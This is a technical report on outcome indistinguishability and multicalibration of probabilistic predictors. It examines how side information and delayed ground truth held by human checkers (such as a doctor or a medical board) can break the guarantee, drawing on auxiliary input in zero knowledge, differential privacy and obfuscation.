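# Side information and delayed ground truth available to human checkers

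## What an indistinguishability guarantee assumes the checker can see

Many predictions are probabilities. For example, a program might read a cancer patient's file and estimate a 0.7 chance of surviving five years. It is hard to say what would make that number correct, because we only observe whether the patient survives, not the probability. If the file held only an age and a tumour size, a statistician could count how many patients with the same file survived. But modern files hold so many measurements that no two patients have the same one, so there is no group to count.

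Computer scientists get around this problem with an idea from cryptography. They test whether anyone could detect that the program's probabilities are wrong, rather than whether the probabilities are right. They use the probabilities to generate an outcome for each patient, then see whether any procedure of a stated kind can tell the generated outcomes from the real ones. If none can, the program meets the guarantee. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) named this guarantee and developed its theory. The guarantee appeals to people who rely on human checkers because it seems to ensure that a checker of limited powers will find nothing to object to. But it depends on what the checker can see, and a doctor usually sees more than the model does.

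### The definition

The *representation* X of a case is the recorded description the model receives, consisting of the patient's age, scan and laboratory values encoded as a string of bits. The *outcome* Y is 1 if the patient was alive after five years and 0 if not. A *predictor* p is a function that gives each representation X a probability p(X) that Y is 1.

Every case now yields a real pair, (X, Y), and a drawn pair, (X, Y′), where Y′ comes from tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability p(X). The patient is the same in both, and only the origin of the outcome differs.

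A *test*, or *distinguisher*, is a procedure A that takes one pair and answers 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it accepts real pairs and how often it accepts drawn ones. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests and a small tolerance ε if every test A in the class obeys

|Pr(A(X, Y) = 1) − Pr(A(X, Y′) = 1)| ≤ ε.

Accepting is not approval here. A test that accepts drawn pairs more often than real ones has caught the predictor just as surely as one that does the reverse. (Research on forecasting uses the word "test" for an exam that a good forecaster ought to pass, which is a different thing.)

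Suppose a fifth of the patients are over 70, half of those survive, and the predictor gives them an average survival probability of 0.6. A test that accepts when the patient is over 70 and the outcome is 1 (survival) will accept 10% of real pairs and 12% of pairs whose outcomes are drawn from the predictor's probabilities. The test's advantage is 0.02, so the predictor fails at a tolerance of 0.01 but passes this test at 0.05.

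A short identity from the proofs of Dwork and colleagues makes the definition easier to think with. Write q(x) for the true probability of outcome 1 among cases with representation x, and let δ(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), which is 1, 0 or −1 depending on how the test's answer changes with the outcome. Then the advantage equals

|E((q(X) − p(X)) · δ(X))|,

the average error of the predictor, weighted by how the test responds. A test that ignores the outcome has δ = 0 everywhere and so has no advantage at all. The best conceivable test sets δ to 1 wherever the prediction is too low and to −1 wherever it is too high, and its advantage is the average absolute error E|q(X) − p(X)|. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that this is exactly the maximum when the class contains every possible test.

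The guarantee means that the predictor's probabilities are nearly right if it holds against unlimited tests, but it can be far weaker against a restricted class. Dwork and colleagues imagine a world in which half the individuals are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0, but no efficient procedure can tell from the representation who is in which half. A predictor that answers 1/2 for everybody is then off by 1/2 for every person, yet no efficient test detects the error. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection detects.

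They also show how to build such predictors. The procedure starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone, then searches the class for a test with an advantage above ε. If there is one, it shifts the predictions a little in the direction that test's δ indicates and searches again. Each shift reduces the mean squared distance between p and q by at least 3ε²/4. That distance starts at no more than 1, so the search ends within about 4/(3ε²) rounds, or at most 133 for a tolerance of 0.1, however complicated the world is. The procedure moves the predictions toward q, the true frequencies *given the representation*, and cannot improve on them.

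### Four levels of access to the predictor

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives historical patient files, each with an outcome attached, and the outcomes are either the actual ones or ones drawn from the program's predictions. The guarantee holds if the board cannot tell which kind it has. How hard that is for the program depends on what else the board may look at:

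- With *no access*, the board has only the files and outcomes.
- With *sample access*, each file also carries the program's prediction for that patient.
- With *oracle access*, the board may run the program on any patient it likes, including invented ones who resemble the patient in the file.
- With *code access*, the board may read the program itself.

The predictor needed for the guarantee grows steeply in size along this list. For the first two levels, a predictor on the order of 1/ε² times as large as the tests is enough. In the construction in "Outcome Indistinguishability", the size grows exponentially in 1/ε² at the oracle level and doubly exponentially at the code level. Under plausible assumptions about the difficulty of certain counting problems, no construction could avoid heavy computation at the oracle level. The paper draws a political conclusion from this gap, that if courts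 use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the scoring program, because a list of past predictions supports only much weaker tests.

### Multicalibration

The second level is an older idea in another form. A predictor is *calibrated* if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that about 60% of the cases it gives 0.6 have outcome 1. This is a weak requirement. A predictor that gives everyone the overall average is perfectly calibrated, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, but it doesn't distinguish one individual from another. A calibrated predictor can also overestimate one group's risk and underestimate another's, if the errors cancel.

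Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, asked for more: predictions calibrated within every group that computations of a stated kind can pick out. The groups can overlap, and there can be a great many of them. In symbols, for every group S in the collection and every value v that the predictor uses,

|Pr(Y = 1 given X in S and p(X) = v) − v| ≤ α,

with an exemption for slices of a group too thin to measure.

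Multicalibration is nearly equivalent to indistinguishability under sample access. For a group S and a value v, consider the test that accepts when the patient is in S, the prediction is v and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the calibration error on that slice times the share of all patients who fall into it, so if no such test has a noticeable advantage, no sizeable slice can be badly miscalibrated. Conversely, any test breaks up into such groups, one for each combination of outcome and predicted value at which it would accept. Dwork and colleagues prove both directions for predictions rounded to a grid. Multicalibration to within ε/4 on the matching groups gives indistinguishability to within ε. Getting multicalibration to within α from indistinguishability requires a much smaller tolerance, α²γ/m, where γ is the share of the smallest group and m the number of grid values. With α = 0.1,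 a smallest group of 5% and ten grid values, that is 0.00005.

The no-access level corresponds in the same way to *multiaccuracy*, which requires only that the average prediction in each group be right. Suppose everyone's true chance of dying is 1/2 and a predictor assigns 0s and 1s at random. Its averages over simple groups are right, but a board that sees the predictions will notice that only half of the patients predicted to die with certainty died.

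### What every level leaves fixed

The four levels differ in what the test receives about the predictor, but all of them give it the same information about the patient. A board with code access can read the whole program and still has only the X that the program receives, plus an outcome.

In a footnote to *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues write that distinguishers, like predictors, "have access only to the finite representations of individuals". In another, they allow real individuals to be arbitrarily complex and do not assume that Nature, their name for whatever produces the real outcomes, works from the representation alone. So the real outcome may depend on facts about an individual that neither the predictor nor the distinguisher has.

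Even a very detailed representation of a person can lack the fact that matters. Their example is the genome, which identifies everyone apart from identical twins but is no basis for determining whether a person can repay a loan. They add that a human may easily obtain a richer representation, which may make real and drawn outcomes distinguishable again. They suggest recording the new facts and continuing to train, though this works only under certain conditions.

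Later work has mostly extended the theory in other directions. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient method for outcomes with many values, such as the next word-fragment in a text, and for data that arrive one item at a time from a possibly hostile source. Its tests may use the features, the outcome and some statistics of the predicted distribution. The paper calls these statistics "side-information", but they describe the prediction and give a test no new information about the case. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) turns the basic definition into a practical check, using distinguishers trained on held-out data, and its pairs again have the form (X, Y). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for supervising AI systems through debate, also relies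 on a limit on computation, showing that one debater can assign probabilities to the other's claims that the other cannot tell from the truth, with not much more computation than the other uses.

One exception comes from research on fairness. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) consider groups defined partly by attributes Z that the model never receives. One of their examples is African Americans aged 40 or over with a credit score above 700, where the model's inputs X include the score but not age or race. They state that no method can guarantee multicalibration over such groups without the true group data. They can only give an upper bound on the violation, computed from stand-in groups guessed from X, and how good that bound is depends on the guesses and the model. A checker who sees Z poses the same difficulty as the fairness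 auditor, because the checker can sort cases in ways that the certificate never covered.

### Three kinds of extra information

Suppose a patient's chest X-ray shows a shadow. The representation consists of the image and the electronic record, and a predictor puts the probability of cancer at 0.3. The doctor deciding whether to trust that number has several ways to learn more than the representation contains.

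*Side information*, written Z, is something a checker knows about a case that is not in the representation. For example, a patient mentions to the physician while dressing that they have been coughing up blood since the spring, and nobody has recorded it. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes side information as normal in medicine, where a risk score may have only tabular records or images to go on, while the physician can examine the patient. If a physician can correctly say which of two patients with identical X-rays is ill, the physician must know something that is not in the X-ray.

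The biopsy result comes back a month later. This is *delayed ground truth*, the real outcome of the case, known only after the model produced its output.

The doctor may also ask a colleague, who looks at the shadow and takes it for an old scar. This opinion is harder to classify. If the colleague once treated the patient for tuberculosis, the opinion gives the doctor second-hand side information. If the colleague has only studied the same image, the opinion is a function of X, and the doctor gains only a better reading of something the model already had. Alur and colleagues draw the same distinction for experts in general, who may have information outside the inputs, follow a rule outside the class of models under consideration, or both. A guarantee against a rich enough class of tests on (X, Y) would already cover the colleague's skill at reading X-rays, but no class of such tests can cover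 the colleague's memory of treating the tuberculosis.

Delayed ground truth is an unusual item in this list because the formal test already receives an outcome, which gives the checker more than everyday practice does. The medical board reviews the files at least five years after the predictions, when the outcomes are known. The doctor on the day of the X-ray has no outcome, and by the identity above a procedure that uses no outcome has no advantage. Adding Z does not change that, since the patient who coughs blood is the same patient in the real pair and in the drawn one. The doctor can object that 0.3 is too low for someone with that symptom, and may well be right, but this is a judgement about a number and not an attempt to tell real outcomes from drawn ones.

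Under the definition, the board receives only one outcome per file and isn't told whether that outcome is real. But a board member who remembers that the patient died in the second winter can check the outcome in the file against that memory. The definition doesn't account for such independent knowledge.

### A predictor that passes every test

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose the representation carries no information about the outcome, for example because each patient's record contains only a registration number that the clinic assigned at random. Half of all patients have outcome 1, and the predictor outputs 1/2 for everyone.

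A real pair is then a random registration number and an outcome that equals 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the number. A drawn pair has the same distribution, since it also has a random number and its outcome is a fair coin toss. Every test on (X, Y) therefore has an advantage of exactly zero, even with unlimited computing power and access to the predictor's code, which always returns 1/2. The predictor is multicalibrated for every collection of groups defined by registration number. It is also the best possible predictor from X, since q(X) is 1/2 for every patient.

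A checker who knows how these same patients fared can accept a file if its outcome matches the known one and reject it otherwise. This test accepts every real file and, by chance, half of the drawn ones, so the advantage on a single file is 1/2. With twenty files, the chance that every drawn outcome matches is about one in a million.

This differs from the world of Dwork and colleagues in which nobody can efficiently work out who belongs to the certain half. There the representation determines the outcome, but the tests are too weak to exploit it. A stronger class of tests would expose the predictor's errors, and further training could then correct them. Here there is nothing in X to exploit, so the predictor has made no avoidable mistake, and the certificate is true as stated. The checker beats the predictor with a procedure that takes Z as well as X and the outcome in the file, while the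 certificate covered only procedures that take X and the outcome.

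## Non-uniform advice and auxiliary input in cryptography

Cryptographers have had to deal with well-informed adversaries since the 1980s. An attacker usually knows something beforehand, and a security proof that ignores this is of little use. Cryptography models such knowledge in two ways. *Non-uniform advice* is a string that the adversary has from the start and that is the same for all inputs of a given length. *Auxiliary input* is a string that comes with a particular case and may depend on it. For example, a board member reviewing a patient's file has auxiliary input if they remember how the patient fared. Advice does little to weaken an indistinguishability guarantee, but auxiliary input can break one unless the definition allows for it.

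### Advice that is the same for every case

A *uniform* adversary is a single program that handles inputs of every length. It is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the input length. A *non-uniform* adversary may use a different circuit for each input length. Each circuit must be polynomial in size, but it may contain any string that helps with inputs of that length.

The advice string does not have to be computable. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, the advice for inputs of length n could be a single bit that records whether program n ever stops. No algorithm can compute this bit for every n, but a non-uniform adversary is given it. Goldreich (1993), in *A Uniform-Complexity Treatment of Encryption and Zero-Knowledge*, therefore notes that a non-uniform adversary is never weaker than a uniform one and may be stronger.

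*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) gives a more practical example. A hash function turns strings of any length into strings of, say, 160 bits. There are more possible inputs than hashes, so two inputs must share a hash, and a very short program exists that prints such a pair. When engineers call the function secure, they mean that no human knows such a program. Non-uniform advice thus includes things that nobody knows, so a guarantee that holds against it covers more than what people know.

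Cryptographers disagree about which model fits the real world. Goldreich argues for the uniform model because it needs weaker assumptions and because a uniform proof of security also yields a non-uniform one, while a non-uniform proof may not yield a uniform one. However, the uniform proof no longer covers adversaries with uncomputable advice. Goldreich doubts that these exist, since real inputs come from efficient procedures. For human checkers, the non-uniform model looks safer. In medical school, a doctor learns the results of far more work than the doctor could do while reading a file, and a guarantee against all advice of a given length covers those results without anyone having to list them.

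Advice is also easy to fit into outcome indistinguishability. In one proof, Dwork and colleagues replace each test that uses t bits of advice with 2^t tests, one for each possible advice string. A predictor that passes all of them passes the original test whatever the advice was. Ten bits multiply the number of tests by 1,024, but the number of past cases needed to check a finite class of tests grows only with the logarithm of its size, so each further bit adds a fixed number of cases. Long advice does require larger circuits, and the predictor has to grow in proportion to them.

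No advice fixed in advance, however long, helps against the predictor that answers 1/2 for patients with random registration numbers.

### Why harmless conversations can add up to a harmful one

Cryptographers introduced auxiliary input to fix a flaw in the first definition of zero knowledge. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement x is true, and the verifier learns nothing else useful. Formally, every efficient verifier, including one that cheats, must have an efficient simulator that receives only x and produces transcripts that no efficient test can distinguish from the verifier's real conversations with the prover.

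Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced this definition of zero knowledge in 1985. The simulator imitates the conversation between the prover and the verifier, much as the predictor in outcome indistinguishability imitates real outcomes. If the verifier could have produced the whole conversation without the prover, the prover has revealed nothing.

One would expect two such conversations in a row to be as harmless as one. Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990), in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that they need not be. Their counterexample uses a yes-or-no function K that no efficient procedure can compute, and a set S of strings that are 4n bits long, where n is the length of x. No efficient procedure can find a member of S, or tell a random member from a random string. The prover has unlimited computing power and can do both. The conversation has two steps:

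1. The verifier sends a random string of 4n bits.
2. If the string belongs to S, the prover replies with K(x). Otherwise the prover replies with a random member of S.

In a single conversation, the verifier has almost no chance of producing a member of S, so it receives a random member of S. The simulator can send any random string instead, because no efficient test can distinguish the two. The protocol is therefore zero-knowledge by the 1985 definition.

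But the verifier now holds a member of S. In a second conversation, the verifier can send that member back and receive K(x), or the value of K for any other statement of the same length. An efficient simulator can't compute K, so it can't imitate this reply.

The string from the first conversation is useless to an efficient verifier working alone, which is all the 1985 definition requires. It becomes useful once the verifier can show it to someone more powerful. The example is artificial, but Goldreich and Krawczyk point out that the same two steps can be added to any zero-knowledge proof, and their argument relies on no unproven assumption.

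### Giving the simulator the same string

Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, set out the repair, which gives both the verifier and the simulator an extra string y along with the statement x. A proof is *auxiliary-input zero-knowledge* if every efficient verifier V has an efficient simulator M such that, for every true statement x and every string y, no efficient test can tell M(x, y) from the transcript of V's conversation with the prover when V starts with x and y.

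The protocol with the set S fails this definition in its first conversation. The verifier sends a member y of S and receives K(x), but the simulator cannot compute K(x) from the same x and y.

Proofs that do meet the definition can be repeated safely. If a verifier holds three conversations in a row, the overall simulator imitates the first, passes the whole imitation to the simulator for the second as its y, and does the same again for the third. The result is convincing. Suppose some test could tell three real conversations from three simulated ones with an advantage of 0.3. If the real conversations are replaced with simulated ones one at a time, starting with the last, at least one replacement must account for an advantage of 0.1 or more. That replacement changes a single conversation and leaves the earlier ones real, so its advantage is an average over the possible histories of those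 earlier conversations, and at least one history must give an advantage of 0.1 or more. But that history is a possible y, and the definition allows no noticeable advantage for any y, so no such test can exist.

The argument needs both parts of the definition. The simulator must receive y so that it can continue from where the previous conversation ended. The condition must hold for every y because nobody knows in advance which history will be harmful. Goldreich's uniform version relaxes the second requirement slightly, covering only every y that an efficient procedure can generate together with the case, and the repetition argument still works.

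The definition's guarantee is relative to what the verifier already knows, which may be a great deal. The input y may even contain the secret that the prover wants to protect. In that case the simulator has the secret too, and the definition is satisfied as long as the conversation doesn't let the verifier do anything it couldn't already do with y.

The repair required little extra work in practice. Goldreich and Oren observed that every zero-knowledge proof known at the time had one universal simulator, which runs the verifier without examining how it works. Such a simulator handles auxiliary input automatically, because one can treat y as part of the verifier.

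Auxiliary input represents only what the verifier knew before the conversation began. Goldreich and Krawczyk also built two protocols that are each safe with any auxiliary input but unsafe when run side by side. In one, the prover names a set and reveals K(x) to anyone who produces a member of it. In the other, the prover supplies a member of any set the verifier names. A cheating verifier can name the first prover's set in the second conversation, then use the answer to obtain K(x) in the first.

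### When the older definition is enough

The prover in the counterexample needs unlimited computing power to recognise members of S and to compute K. Real provers are ordinary computers that hold a private string, such as a password or the solution to a puzzle. In *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers*, Birrell and Vadhan (2009) asked whether plain zero knowledge, the version without auxiliary input, still holds when the proof is repeated and the prover is efficient in this sense. They found that the answer depends on how much information the tests are given.

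Plain zero knowledge still holds after any constant number of repetitions if the tests may have any advice built in, or if they receive the prover's private string. With two conversations, the first can be replaced by a simulated one while the second stays real. If this noticeably changed the final transcript, a test that holds the prover's private string could take a transcript of the first conversation, run the second conversation by itself, and use the result to distinguish a real first conversation from a simulated one. The definition rules this out, so the replacement makes no noticeable difference. The verifier now simulates the first conversation privately and then has one real conversation, and the definition already supplies a simulator for such a verifier.

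Two repetitions can be enough to leak a secret if the tests are uniform and are given only the statement. Birrell and Vadhan adapt the earlier protocol so that S consists of the strings that a particular hash function maps to zeros. The prover's private string describes the hash function, so an efficient prover can recognise and produce members of S. The statement x is too short to reveal that description. As before, the verifier collects a member of S in the first conversation and exchanges it for a secret in the second. The result assumes that some puzzles whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently.

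Birrell and Vadhan summarize the two results by saying that plain zero knowledge is preserved under a constant number of repetitions if and only if the tests are at least as powerful as the prover. They leave open the case where the number of repetitions grows with the length of the statement, because their simulator's running time may then grow too fast. They also do not consider proofs of different statements one after another, or proofs inside larger protocols, where they expect that something like auxiliary input is necessary.

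### A goal that outside knowledge defeats

Some goals cannot be met even when both sides get the same string. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can achieve this in general.

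Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They learn little about her height from this alone, but they can work it out once they look up the Lithuanian average, whether or not she is in the database.

The general proof replaces the height remark with a coded message. Let w be the statistics a user can learn from the database, and let s be an ℓ-bit secret about someone.

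1. A person who knows the data distils w into a string r of ℓ bits that looks random to anybody who doesn't know w. Standard procedures called *randomness extractors* do this, with the help of a short random seed.
2. This person adds s and r bit by bit without carrying, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The sum and the seed together are the auxiliary input z.
3. An adversary who has z and access to the database learns w, computes r, subtracts it and reads off s.
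4. A simulator who has z but no access to the database sees only s hidden under an almost random string, and can do little better than guess.

The argument requires statistics that are hard to guess in advance. For a secret of ℓ = 20 bits, each possible value of w must have a probability somewhat below 2^−60. The adversary's chance of success then exceeds the simulator's by at least 1 − (γ + μ + e + 2^−ℓ), where γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the right length, μ is the best chance of exposing one without z, and e measures how far r is from truly random. With γ and μ at 0.01 and e at 0.001, the gap is about 0.98.

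Adding noise to the statistics doesn't prevent this, because some extractors tolerate errors in w. Limiting the adversary's computing power doesn't prevent it either, because the attack takes little computation. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is arguably contrived, but people do make remarks like the one about height.

Giving the simulator the same auxiliary input z as the adversary repaired zero knowledge, but it fails here because a database has to be useful. A zero-knowledge conversation conveys only that the statement x is true, which the simulator may assume. Users learn new facts from a database, and for any such fact there is some auxiliary information that would turn it into a disclosure. Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not, whereas a user of a public database may also be the adversary.

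### Changing what the promise is relative to

The answer was to promise less. *Differential privacy*, which Dwork and McSherry formulated in this form in 2006, compares two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M satisfies it, for a small number ε, if for every set T of possible outputs and every such pair of databases D₁ and D₂

Pr(M(D₁) in T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D₂) in T).

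Under differential privacy with ε = 0.05, one person's participation makes no output more than about 5% more likely. Terry Gross's height may still be revealed, but keeping her record out of the database would not have prevented that.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, worked out what differential privacy means for an adversary with arbitrary side information. They represent that information as a prior probability distribution over all possible databases, which the adversary updates by Bayes' rule after seeing the output. They then compare what the adversary concludes if the procedure used one person's record with what the adversary would conclude from the same output if a blank had replaced that record. For ε = 0.05, their proof implies that the probability the adversary assigns to any statement about the data differs by at most about 0.11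 between the two cases, whatever the adversary believed beforehand.

Differential privacy does not compare the adversary's beliefs before and after the release, and a study of smoking and lung disease shows why. An insurer who knew nothing of the connection will raise Alice's premium after reading the study if she smokes, whether or not she took part. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) makes the same point, that without further assumptions one cannot separate what a release teaches about the population from what it teaches about one person. One such assumption is that the adversary already knows every record except the target's. Comparing beliefs before and after the release then makes sense, because the adversary has nothing left to learn about the other records.

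*Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) shows that publishing an exact average can be safe against an attacker who knows only the distribution the data came from, but unsafe against one with side information about the sample itself. For example, anyone who knows 99 of 100 salaries and the exact average can calculate the last salary.

The definition also depends on comparing probabilities by their ratio. Kasiviswanathan and Smith consider a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, or one in a million for a million people. A rule that limited only the difference between probabilities would therefore allow this procedure, even though it always exposes somebody. The advantage in outcome indistinguishability is also a difference between probabilities,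 so a small tolerance there can also hide large errors about a few people.

### Obfuscated programs, and why advice is no substitute

*Obfuscating* a program means rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can learn anything from its code that they could not learn by running it. Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that some specially constructed programs cannot be obfuscated in this sense, but it still seemed possible that ordinary ones could be. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, showed that there is less reason to hope for this when the adversary has additional information. Their definition represents this information as a string z, which is given both to an adversary who has the code and to a simulator who can only run the program.

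They give an example of how such a z arises. Alice wants her assistant Bob to read her encrypted mail about travel, so she gives him an obfuscated program that decrypts a message and shows it only if it concerns travel. A month later she gives him another for mail about recruiting. Both programs contain the same secret key, so when Bob studies one program, the other is auxiliary input that depends on the one he is studying.

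Goldwasser and Kalai prove that many natural programs cannot be obfuscated even when the auxiliary input z is unrelated to the particular program. They mainly study *filter programs*, which compute a value for x only if the user also supplies a solution to the puzzle that x represents. Filters built around standard encryption or pseudorandom functions are impossible to obfuscate even with such unrelated input, if the puzzles come from a sufficiently hard family. When z may depend on the program, they show that at least one of two broad classes is impossible to obfuscate. However, a program that only checks a password can be obfuscated against unrelated auxiliary input whenever it can be obfuscated at all.

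Goldwasser and Kalai explain in a footnote that a fixed z differs from advice even when it is unrelated to the program. For example, z could be a list of puzzles whose solutions would let the simulator succeed. If z is part of the adversary's own circuit, the simulator can depend on that adversary and have the solutions built into its circuit. If z is an input, a single simulator must work for every z, so it has to solve the puzzles itself, which it can't do efficiently. Goldreich had made the same observation about zero knowledge, and called auxiliary input and non-uniformity "orthogonal".

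In encryption, however, advice does replace auxiliary input. Suppose a hint about the message, such as its first word, helps an eavesdropper break the code. The hint must then help for at least one particular first word. If we consider only messages that begin with that word and build the word into the eavesdropper's circuit, the eavesdropper breaks the code on these messages with advice and no auxiliary input. Goldreich uses this argument to show that, against non-uniform adversaries, secure encryption remains secure when the adversary has partial information about the message. The argument works because secure encryption must be secure for every distribution of messages, including the one in which all messages begin with the same word.

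### Two kinds of human knowledge

A doctor's general training resembles advice because the doctor brings the same knowledge to every file. That knowledge comes from textbooks, experience with earlier patients, and a sense of how people live and what they leave out when they talk to doctors. A test that uses it still takes only X and an outcome as inputs, so certifying the predictor against a larger class of tests can account for it.

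What the patient tells the doctor while dressing resembles auxiliary input, because it comes with this case and depends on it. The board member's memory of how the patients fared also resembles auxiliary input, because the guarantee applies to tests fixed before the case arises, and nobody could have recorded the outcomes before they occurred. This is less obvious because the memory could later be written down as a table of registration numbers and outcomes and built into a test, as advice would be.

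The comparison with auxiliary input fails at an important point. In zero knowledge the simulator receives y, so it can use whatever the verifier could have used. A predictor receives X and never learns what the patient told the doctor. If the predictor for the random registration numbers also had the board member's table, it could give each patient's real outcome a probability of 1, and the board member would have no advantage left. Without the table, its imitation has to stand up to someone who knows more than it does. Goldreich and Oren could demand success for every y because the simulator shares it. No predictor that lacks Z can meet the same demand in an uncertain world, since Z might be the outcome itself. (Very short messages are a partial exception in cryptography: Chung, Lui and Pass, in *From Weak to Strong Zero-Knowledge and Applications*, show that an efficient simulator can often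 invent a convincing substitute for a message of a few bits.)

Differential privacy protects against every adversary, even though the procedure that adds the noise doesn't know what the adversary knows. This is possible because the noise is independent of the adversary's knowledge. Whatever the adversary knows about Alice is the same whether or not the procedure used her record, so it doesn't help tell the two cases apart. This argument doesn't carry over to outcome indistinguishability, which compares the real outcome with the drawn one. The patient's remark about coughing blood is connected with the real outcome through the illness, but with the drawn outcome only through X, so it can help distinguish them.

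The argument from encryption does not apply here either. Using it would mean considering only the patients who mention coughing blood and treating the remark as advice. But these patients are a different population with a different survival rate, and the predictor's certificate covers only the full population and the groups that tests can pick out from X. How much of the guarantee remains therefore depends on how much Z reveals about the outcome beyond X.

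## Which side information breaks the guarantee, and by how much

Side information can break an outcome indistinguishability guarantee if it helps predict the outcome better than the representation alone does. The more it helps, the larger the possible failure. A fact that adds no predictive information beyond the representation can also break the guarantee if it is too hard to work out from the representation. The derivation below is new to this report but uses only standard facts about averages, probability and information.

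### The advantage of a checker who knows Z

Suppose each patient's file includes side information Z, which the checker sees but the predictor does not. A patient's real and drawn files then have the same X and Z, and the drawn outcome is 1 with probability p(X), whatever Z is.

Write q(X, Z) for the true probability that Y is 1 given both the representation and the side information, and q(X), as before, for the probability given the representation alone. Thus q(X) is the average of q(X, Z) over all patients who share the representation X. For a test A that takes X, Z and an outcome, let

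g(X, Z) = A(X, Z, 1) − A(X, Z, 0).

This is the earlier δ(X) with Z as a further input.

Since an outcome is either 0 or 1, the test's answer always equals A(X, Z, 0) plus g(X, Z) times the outcome. The term A(X, Z, 0) is the same for real and drawn files, so it cancels when we compare acceptance rates. For given X and Z, the real outcome averages q(X, Z) and the drawn outcome averages p(X). The test's advantage is therefore

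|E(g(X, Z) · (q(X, Z) − p(X)))|.

Hu and colleagues prove the version without Z, and their argument also covers randomized tests, for which g can take any value between −1 and 1. As before, the best test follows the sign of the error, so its advantage is E|q(X, Z) − p(X)|. This is never less than the best advantage without Z, because a checker can ignore Z.

To find out what Z contributes, split the predictor's error into two parts:

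q(X, Z) − p(X) = (q(X) − p(X)) + (q(X, Z) − q(X)).

The difference q(X) − p(X) is the error that someone with unlimited computing power could find from the representation. Ordinary tests, which take only X and an outcome, can detect it. The difference q(X, Z) − q(X) is what Z adds to anyone's knowledge of the outcome, and these tests miss it because it averages to zero over the patients who share a representation.

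### Side information that a larger class of tests can cover

If Z adds no information about the outcome beyond what X provides, then q(X, Z) equals q(X) and only the ordinary error remains. The guarantee then still holds if the class of ordinary tests is rich enough, and how rich it must be depends on where Z comes from.

The side information Z may be the same for every patient, as a doctor's general training is. Z is then non-uniform advice, and the guarantee covers the doctor if the class includes tests with that knowledge built in.

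A larger class takes more data to check. To estimate a test's advantage from past cases, an auditor can average δ(X) · (Y − p(X)), which lies between −1 and 1, where δ(X) is the ordinary version of g. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that n cases are enough to estimate the advantages of N tests, all to within t and with a chance of failure of at most η, if

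n ≥ 2 ln(2N/η) / t².

For 1,000 tests, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives about 8,500 cases. If each test may also use any 20 bits of advice, there are about a billion tests to check, but the number of cases rises only to about 19,600. Each further bit adds about 555 cases.

That is a modest increase for a few bits, but doctors know far more than that. A million bits is about 20,000 words of plain English, and allowing for every possible advice text of that length would require about 555 million cases. If the auditor knows which text the doctor has read, only one version of each test is needed, and 8,500 cases are enough again. Counting tests can also overstate the number of cases needed, since many texts would lead a doctor to nearly the same judgements. Hu and colleagues replace the count with a measure called the fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number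 of cases on which the tests can produce every possible pattern of high and low responses. It can be finite even when there are infinitely many tests.

Z may also differ between patients but be easy to compute from the record. For example, if body mass index is not in the file, a doctor can calculate it from the recorded height and weight, but so can a test on X. If computing Z takes t steps and using it takes another s, a guarantee against all tests of s + t steps also holds against the doctor.

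Finally, Z may be new information that has no bearing on the outcome once X is known. Suppose a patient tells the doctor about thirty years of smoking that the record already lists. Across the population, people who make such remarks have more lung cancer. But among patients with the same record, those who mention their smoking may get lung cancer at the same rate as those who don't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for a condition of this kind, with an expert's forecast in place of Z.

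When q(X, Z) equals q(X), an ordinary test can do as well as A, which uses Z. This test, called the averaged test, takes the patient's record, draws a Z at random from the values that patients with that record have, and then runs A. Its advantage is the same as A's because only the average of g over the patients with a given record matters. The guarantee therefore limits A if the class includes the averaged test. This is usually a mild requirement. For example, if Z is a coin toss, the averaged test can toss its own coin. But the requirement matters a great deal when values of Z are hard to generate.

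### Side information that predicts the outcome

If patients with the same record but different Z have different outcomes, the guarantee may fail no matter how large the class of ordinary tests is. By the split above, a checker who knows Z can exceed the averaged test's advantage by at most E|q(X, Z) − q(X)|.

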